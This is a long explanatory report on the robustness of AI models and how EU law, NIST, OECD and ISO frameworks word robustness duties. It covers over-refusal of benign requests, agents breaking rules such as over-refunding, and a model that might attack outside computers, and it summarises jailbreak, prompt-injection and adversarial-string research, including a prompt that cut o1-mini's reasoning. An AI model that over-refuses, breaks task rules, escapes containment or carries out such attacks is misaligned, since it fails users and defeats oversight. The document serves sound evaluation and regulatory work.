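The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute draws on two years of research on a larger set of more than 30 advanced systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards. However, UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The improvement was uneven, with much stronger defences for some systems and some kinds of request, particularly those about biological misuse. General capability would probably have strengthened defences more evenly, so the pattern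 suggests that developers concentrated on the dangers that worried them most.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The objection that robustness improves by itself as models become more capable is most plausible for problems that involve no attacker, which are the majority. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the paper used the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors.

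Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, injected technical faults, and changed the format of data and tools, for example by writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency (four metrics) covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
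- Robustness (three) covers technical faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability (three) covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two.
- Safety (two) covers how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding too much money, and how severe the violations are.

Each robustness metric is a ratio:

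robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 after someone rewords the instructions. Its robustness is 72 / 80 = 0.9. An agent that drops from 40 tasks to 36 also scores 0.9, although it completes half as many. The ratio therefore removes the advantage that a capable model has in AdvGLUE. But like average accuracy, it doesn't change if rewording makes the agent fail some tasks and complete an equal number that it previously failed.

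Overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The three components did not all change in the same way, however, and robustness was not the main reason reliability lagged behind accuracy.

Consistency was the weakest area. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for five successes or five failures out of five, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. Scores were low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task.

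Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and changed formats, which leaves little room for improvement. The fault test was also mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore ended in a lasting fault, and an agent that made ten calls had about a 19% chance of encountering one.

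Rewording caused more problems, and its effect varied widely between models. Most frontier models were robust on τ-bench, where few sequences of actions make sense, but several did much worse on GAIA, where reading the task slightly differently can lead to a different web search. The newest models showed modest improvement. Robustness on GAIA was one of the few measures that clearly rose with release date and accuracy, and larger models were generally more robust. Faghih and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust to reworded benchmark questions.

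For predictability, newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately. They also became better at identifying which tasks they had failed on τ-bench, but on GAIA this ability stagnated or declined. An agent that can estimate that it succeeds 70% of the time, but can't identify its failures, can't help its user decide which answers to check.

Recent models broke fewer safety rules, and most violations were minor or moderate. The researchers left safety out of the overall average because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and behaves well otherwise would still score highly. Their separate safety score has the same problem to a lesser degree. It equals one minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, so an agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the mildest kind, with a severity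 of 0.25, in 4% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Even perfect accuracy guarantees robustness only if the test includes altered inputs, since a model could solve every task as written and still fail when someone rewords it.

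The study used two benchmarks with one software setup each, and a single task makes up nearly 4% of the τ-bench set. It deliberately excluded adversarial attacks, so its fairly encouraging robustness results do not extend to them.

### Larger models and stronger attacks

Commercial models differ in size, data and safety training, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models of different sizes from the same family, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of them to classify text, for example as spam or not, then used a computer search to optimise a short string that would cause an error when added to the text. They attacked only texts that a model had classified correctly, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

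Without special training, larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film review classification, the attack worked nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model of one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it worked more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

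Adversarial training improved robustness far more reliably than increasing model size alone. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples, and their robustness generalized further. After training on adversarial strings at the end of a text, they also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, while small models improved much less. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

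Attackers also benefited from more computing power. Howe and colleagues calculated how much more compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for training. For every model size, the attacker's compute grew more slowly than the defender's. In a hypothetical case where it grew with the square root of the defender's, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double what the attacker needs. Larger models took more compute to attack at every level of training, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. That prediction extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters, and assumes that attackers do not invent more efficient methods. Better models can also serve as attackers, as GPT-Red does.

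### More time to reason

Reasoning models can spend more computation on a request before answering, which may help them notice an attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. Attackers succeeded more often with longer passages, but for any fixed length, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The results were much the same for instructions hidden in web pages.

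The model was also harder for people to break at higher reasoning levels. Forty red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Of the attacks found at other levels, 36% still worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker could remove the malicious intent from a forbidden request and ask for general information on the same subject, which the developer's policy might allow. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot make a vague law clear. They also found a prompt that got o1-mini to reason less, which made other attacks more effective.

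Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, showed that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust if attackers cannot see the intermediate steps, but consistently makes them less robust if attackers can. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, for example after adversarial training. Like larger model size, extra reasoning seems to make separate safety work more effective.

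### Trade-offs with accuracy and helpfulness

Evidence that robustness and ordinary performance conflict would challenge the objection more strongly. The idea of such a conflict became prominent through work on image classifiers, especially *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018), which constructed a case where the conflict is unavoidable.

In terms of X-rays, suppose one strong cue matches the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot alter it with small changes. There are also many faint cues, each barely better than chance. A classifier that combines the faint cues can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse all of them by changing each one slightly. A robust classifier has to ignore them and settle for 95%. If p is the probability that the strong cue is right and δ is a classifier's ordinary error rate, then

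accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary images is at most 19% accurate under attack. This is because an attacked image of a sick patient combines a strong cue for pneumonia with faint cues against it. A healthy patient whose strong cue is misleading produces the same combination, so a classifier that gets the healthy patient right must get the attacked image wrong.

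The theorem covers only one kind of data. The 63 image classifiers in *Safetywashing* fit it loosely, since the more accurate ones tended to be less resistant to computed pixel changes. By contrast, the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained usually kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Extra reasoning generally improves both accuracy and robustness.

For chatbots, the downside of robustness is more often that they refuse harmless requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models. The models' resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with how readily they answered benign requests. Differences in one thus accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the other (0.39² ≈ 0.15), so the trade-off is a tendency that developers can partly avoid. The table shows consecutive model generations from three companies, with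 scores out of 100. The altered-text tests are AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++.

| Model | Altered text | Jailbreaks | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 62.7 | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 61.6 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Grok 3 | 66.3 | 47.4 | 94.4 |
| Grok 4 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 88.3 |

All three companies' models became more resistant to jailbreaks, but OpenAI's and xAI's also refused more harmless requests, while Anthropic's refused fewer. The gains against jailbreaks, between 26 and 39 points, are far larger than the changes on altered text. If capability were the main cause, the 2024 correlations would suggest the reverse, so deliberate safety training is a more likely explanation. However, the jailbreak tests use published methods, and a new attack might succeed more often.

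Deniz and colleagues also conclude that training matters more than size once a model is large enough. The overall score of the Qwen3.5 family rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gained only about three more points by 27 billion. In the most extreme case, training a model to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 reduced its altered-text score from 56.9 to 2.6. They attribute the drop to a training method that leaves the model overconfident and brittle. But guessing would score far more than 2.6 on questions with two or three possible answers, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

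### What developers can leave to ordinary progress

Robustness to accidental changes in the input generally improves as models become more capable. A developer can expect a more capable model to answer more questions correctly despite typos, unusual photographs or a changed date format. Rewording on open-ended tasks is a partial exception, because models still differ widely in how well they handle it.

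Developers have to work separately on resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections. They must decide what the model should refuse, write rules clear enough to apply, and train and test the model against attacks. A more capable model learns more from this work, but it also does more damage when an attack succeeds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. If half as many attacks succeed against a new model but each does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half.

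Even a perfect correlation between robustness and capability would show only that more capable models fail less often, not that they fail rarely enough to be safe. Ren and colleagues reasonably advise safety researchers to leave problems that scaling will solve and work on those that will remain. This advice helps set research priorities, but a hospital has to decide whether the models available today are robust enough to use. Robustness can improve with capability and still be a safety property, just as engineers still test car brakes as safety equipment even though brakes have improved along with the rest of the car.

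## How responsible-AI frameworks word robustness requirements

The main frameworks for responsible AI all call for robustness, but none sets a level that a model must reach, so a hospital cannot rely on them alone to decide whether a model is robust enough. They also differ on what robustness covers, and some classify resistance to attack as security instead.

### Reliability, security or safety

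NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems and puts robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, and says a system should also behave in ways that limit harm in an unexpected setting. Adversarial examples come under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient". Under safety, which is also a separate characteristic, organisations should show that a system can fail safely outside the limits of its knowledge, and their safety metrics should reflect its reliability and robustness. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

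The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, cover robustness, security and safety in a single principle. Under this principle, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The research agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues similarly puts accidents and attacks under one heading. The OECD principle is only a few lines long and has no legal force. Governments are supposed to turn it into their own rules, so nobody can test a product against it directly.

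ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. No model could meet this definition literally, since even the best pneumonia detector cannot stay accurate when the image is completely black. A companion series, ISO/IEC 24029, describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. The first part, which CEN-CENELEC adopted for Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*, gives background on existing methods. The second covers formal methods, such as proofs of local robustness, and a draft third part covers statistical methods. The series can help a tester choose a method, but the tester still has to decide what the model must withstand and how well.

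### Articles 15 and 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these documents with the force of law. The European Commission's *Article 15* states that the Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans may provide this robustness, so a system with a fragile model and a reliable fallback can comply.

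Paragraph 5 covers adversarial inputs under cybersecurity. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market under their own names, must protect those systems against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

Legal scholars don't always follow this division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which discusses accidental failures separately, describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when users or third parties try to subvert its safeguards. Because it includes users, this description is broader than the wording of paragraph 5. Someone who hides a prompt injection in a web page is clearly a third party, but it is debatable whether paragraph 5 covers a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot they are entitled to use. Nolte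 et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance, so the two duties differ mainly in the source of the disruption.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets Article 15 as covering data drift, the gradual change of inputs over time, although the article does not mention distribution shift by name. The paper proposes checks for auditors, such as confirming that the provider monitors changes in the data, has tested the system on edge cases, and has deliberately injected faults in realistic conditions. These checks establish that the provider did the monitoring and testing, but a system could pass them all and still perform badly on images from a new scanner.

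Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold determines which models need testing but doesn't set a standard for their performance. According to *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a technical interpretation of the Act, providers must evaluate their models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A provider that finds a weakness through adversarial testing and documents it has met the testing duty, although a separate duty to mitigate systemic risks may require it to fix the weakness.

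The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for these providers to show that they comply. It calls for safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, and again sets no numerical threshold, but it is more specific about who should act. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

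| Document | Where it places robustness | What the model must withstand | Who must act | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Reliability, with attacks under security | A variety of circumstances, including unexpected settings | Organisations that choose to use it | None |
| OECD AI Principles | Together with security and safety | Normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions | Everyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, without legal force | None |
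| ISO/IEC 22989 | Trustworthiness | "Any circumstances" | Nobody, since it only defines terms | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Trustworthiness | Whatever the tester specifies | Testers who choose to use it | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Beside accuracy and cybersecurity, with attacks under cybersecurity | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and attacks | Providers of high-risk systems | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Model evaluation and safety mitigations | Adversarial testing, including jailbreaks | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | None for robustness |

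The company responsible for a system's robustness under the Act may not be the one that can fix its flaws. If a small firm builds a high-risk triage assistant on another company's language model, the firm must meet Article 15. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) notes that language model developers' duties are largely limited to factsheets unless they build the system themselves. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the largest models. Xian and colleagues point out that changing a model's weights is expensive and up to its provider, whereas a user can cheaply switch to a more robust prompt. The small firm can also add filters and fallbacks, but it may have to wait for the developer to repair the model.

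### The EU timetable and the missing robustness standard

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, such as lifts.

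Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems already on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing a product's foundation model could well qualify, but a provider that planned for such replacements in its assessment might argue that it does not.

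A new provision in the AI Act allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for some embedded systems where product law already gives equal or better protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

Article 55 and the other rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and fines for the models' providers became possible a year later. The more detailed duties of Article 15 will not apply for at least another year.

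The lawmakers said the delay was partly due to the late arrival of technical standards. A harmonised standard is a detailed specification that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August. They announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well.

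The only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far covers quality management. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The robustness standard is at a much earlier stage. Robustness was originally going to share a document with accuracy, a project that DIN, the German standards institute, dates to May 2025. It now has its own part, EN 18229-5, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Work on the earlier version may carry over.

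The standard covering attacks is further along because a different working group is writing it. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went to public consultation in May 2026, and publication is forecast for January 2027. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability. Europe may therefore have an agreed way to judge defences against adversarial examples well before it has one for judging robustness to a change of scanner.

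The quality management standard took about a year to go from consultation to the Official Journal. If the robustness standard takes as long, its draft will need to enter consultation around the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers non-binding advice in its *Robustness guideline*.

Standards bodies have also drawn complaints about access and transparency. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions of robustness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the drafting of standards more transparent.

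The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### Behaviour, changes and tolerance

"Appropriate robustness" cannot be tested until someone specifies three things: the behaviour that should stay stable, the changes it should survive, and how much deterioration is tolerable. Tamponi and colleagues call the first two "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". If B is a score for the behaviour, S is the set of changes and t is the tolerance, a testable requirement might be

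B(normal conditions) − B(conditions after change s) ≤ t, for every change s in S.

Suppose a pneumonia detector catches 94% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, but on images from a new scanner those figures fall to 91% and 78%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the detector is robust to the new scanner if the behaviour being judged is catching pneumonia, where it loses three points, but not if it is clearing healthy patients, where it loses 12. Without further guidance, either choice of behaviour could be called appropriate.

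The right choice depends on which errors do harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children, which should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it rejects many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms. The relevant changes also vary. Designers of self-driving cars have to consider attackers, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not.

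The tolerance also needs a stated scope, either the average across scanners or every scanner, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them. Xian and colleagues distinguish group robustness, which concerns the gap between the best-served and worst-served patient groups, from instance robustness, which matters when every case has to meet a minimum. A stricter tolerance requires a larger test.

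EU lawmakers came closer to a full specification in another part of the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The law's explanatory text describes when safeguards are adequate:

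- The behaviour is clear. The system should not generate this material.
- The changes include known and foreseeable misuse, and also foreseeable ways around the safeguards that require no significant technical modification. A reworded prompt would presumably count, but retraining the model to remove its safeguards probably would not.
- The tolerance is vague. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

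This is a rough threat model written into law. A tester could use it to design an attack, but would still have to decide how many successful attacks to allow before a model fails the test.

### Two ways to test a model that reads patient records

Xian and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose the changes in a robustness test, using a model that reads electronic health records as an example. A threat-based test sets a limit on the size of a change and looks for failures within that limit. A priority-based test uses the errors people expect in practice.

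Suppose such a model checks each new prescription against the patient's record. One patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor prescribes ibuprofen. The model should warn the doctor, because taking both drugs increases the risk of bleeding.

For text, the size of a change is often the edit distance, the number of single characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace. A threat-based requirement might be

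for every record r′ with edit distance(r, r′) ≤ 2, warning(r′) = warning(r).

A 1,000-character record written with 100 different symbols has about 200,000 variants one edit away and about 20 billion two edits away, so a tester has to search for the most damaging ones or attempt a proof.

The two-character limit covers some changes that should alter the model's response. Two edits turn "hypertension" (high blood pressure) into "hypotension" (low blood pressure), and the model should then warn against drugs that lower blood pressure. A model that met the requirement literally would ignore the difference. The limit also excludes changes that the requirement should cover. Replacing "warfarin" with its brand name, Coumadin, takes five edits but does not alter the medicine, and a missing medication list may change the record by hundreds of characters.

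For a priority-based test, the hospital would write down the problems it expects in its records and the right response to each:

- Typing errors and abbreviations from real notes should not affect the warning.
- A brand name should lead to the same warning as the generic name.
- An irrelevant old note about another illness should make no difference.
- If the medication list is missing, the model should state that it cannot check the prescription.

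In the last case the right behaviour changes with the input, which the threat-based formula does not allow. Xian and colleagues make similar exceptions in their sample specification for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. The assistant should handle scanners from the four leading manufacturers and common image faults, but it may refuse the task if the image quality is too low. They expect testers to turn each item in the specification into a small number of quantitative tests.

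The choice of test can decide the result. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, the model warns about 970 when the records are clean, 960 when they contain typical typing errors and 890 when they use brand names. If the warning rate may fall by at most two percentage points, the model passes the test with typing errors and fails the one with brand names. For 600 of the original 970, an automated search finds an edit of at most two characters that suppresses the warning. That number is alarming, though nearly all of those edits might be ones no doctor would make.

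Xian and colleagues criticise threat-based tests for covering many situations that don't occur in reality. They recommend basing specifications on priorities, but note that the two approaches overlap and are compatible. However, priority-based tests include only problems that somebody thought of. If patients can send messages that become part of the record, one of them might add an instruction telling the model to approve a particular drug. A test limited to two edits would miss this too, because the instruction could easily be 100 characters long. A better limit would be based on what the attacker can actually change, such as any text of up to 500 characters in the message field. The hospital could then use priorities to test for accidents and a realistic threat model to test for attacks.

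### Benchmark scores as evidence

A provider may prefer to support its claims with scores on existing benchmarks, which are cheaper than tests designed for one hospital. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined how far people can rely on such scores for real decisions. They read the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks for language models and identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures.

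They sorted the problems into five groups. A benchmark may cover too little of what the user cares about, give wrong results, give inconsistent results, be hard to understand, or lose its value over time. They then scored each benchmark with a system called BenchRisk. Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, on the assumption that it will occur unless the benchmark's designers have done something about it. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it:

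points = risk before countermeasures − risk after countermeasures.

One of the 57 problems is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. A developer could adjust a model until it passed a jailbreak test without making it safer against new attacks. McGregor and colleagues gave this problem a severity of 0.8. The designers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restrict how often developers can run it, which reduces the problem's likelihood by 70%. AILuminate therefore earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns nothing for this item.

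All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of the five groups. This does not mean that each had all 57 problems, or that anyone had shown its scores to be wrong. The severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and experts can disagree. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Their overall agreement was 0.53, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

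Many of the benchmarks were also never intended for safety decisions. When the questions are public, researchers can check one another's results and see where a model goes wrong, but developers can also train on them, which is a problem for a regulator. A benchmark that served research well could therefore be poor evidence that a product meets Article 15. The regulator would need to know who had access to the questions, how often the developer ran the test and how closely its inputs resemble those in actual use.

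### Safety cases

A safety case begins with a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each rather than relying on a single score. Engineers have long used such arguments for nuclear plants and railways.

For the prescription checker, the main claim might be that no more than one prescription in 100,000 will be dangerous and reach a patient. Suppose 0.3% of prescriptions are dangerous, the model fails to warn about 3% of those, and pharmacists overlook 10% of the ones that the model missed. Then the rate is

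0.003 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.000009, or 0.9 in 100,000.

The hospital would need evidence for each of the three numbers. Its own records could supply the first, and priority-based tests could supply the second. For the third, it would need to measure how often pharmacists catch errors that the model has missed. They may catch these less often than errors in general. If the hospital's records use brand names, the invented trial suggests that the model misses 11% of dangerous prescriptions. The rate would then rise to 3.3 in 100,000, and the claim would fail.

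The hospital can also use this calculation to justify its tolerance. With the other two numbers fixed, the model can miss at most about 3.3% of dangerous prescriptions. This limit gives "appropriate" robustness a definite meaning, but only for this hospital and this claim. If the hospital changes its record software or employs fewer pharmacists, it has to make the case again.

A safety case can also support a claim about a model still in training, for example that it will not attack outside computers. The developer might point out that the model has no live internet connection and that an emergency system can halt it within a minute of an order. A reviewer would then need evidence that the model cannot get online another way. The reviewer would also need to know how quickly someone would notice an attack and give the order, and how much damage a fast agent could do in the minute after that.

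The Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to explain in a report why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A list of test results alone would not satisfy this requirement.

A safety case can be wrong, and mistakes in a long one can be hard to find. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the work on the safety case had been incompetent and complacent, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. AI developers could easily make a similar assumption in their own safety cases, because they have a commercial interest in concluding that their models are safe. An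 independent reviewer who looks for false premises and can test them on the model offers some protection.

### For and against open-ended wording

Lawmakers have good reason to avoid numerical robustness limits, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers uses ranging from exam grading to critical infrastructure, and a limit that suited one would be wrong for another. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* therefore proposes criteria for adjusting robustness and other safeguards to the risk involved.

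A fixed test can also become outdated. The Commission asked for its standards in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, and a list of attacks written into law then would have omitted most of those that testers use now. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests because they had become too easy for its models. A duty to match the state of the art becomes stricter as defences improve, without any amendment. It also fits NIST's advice, drawn from Vassilev's work, to keep searching for new attacks and updating safeguards.

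The objection to open-ended wording is that it lets developers choose easy tests. Suppose a mediocre model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten reasonable robustness tests. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A developer who runs all ten and reports only the best result will therefore almost always be able to report a pass. The developer need not be dishonest, since it may sincerely believe that the test its model passed is the most relevant. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that publishes results from a harder test will look less safe than its rivals.

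Tamponi and colleagues worry about arbitrary choices of this kind and about the burden on companies that do not know what the law expects of them. They propose general standards for terms and principles, with more specific ones for each field, such as medical imaging. A shared, regularly updated collection of tests would support these standards, and companies could suggest additions. This would make it harder for companies to choose easy tests, without requiring the same test for every system. Developing these standards and tests would take a long time, because Europe does not yet have even the general standard for robustness.

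The objection is strongest when developers can keep their choices private. A law can let developers choose the behaviour, the changes and the tolerance but require them to state those choices before testing and publish every result. The AI Act requires some of this disclosure. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a duty to include information about robustness, such as metrics and their limitations, in the instructions for use. If the instructions for the prescription checker mention only typing errors, a hospital whose doctors write "Coumadin" will know it has to run its own test.
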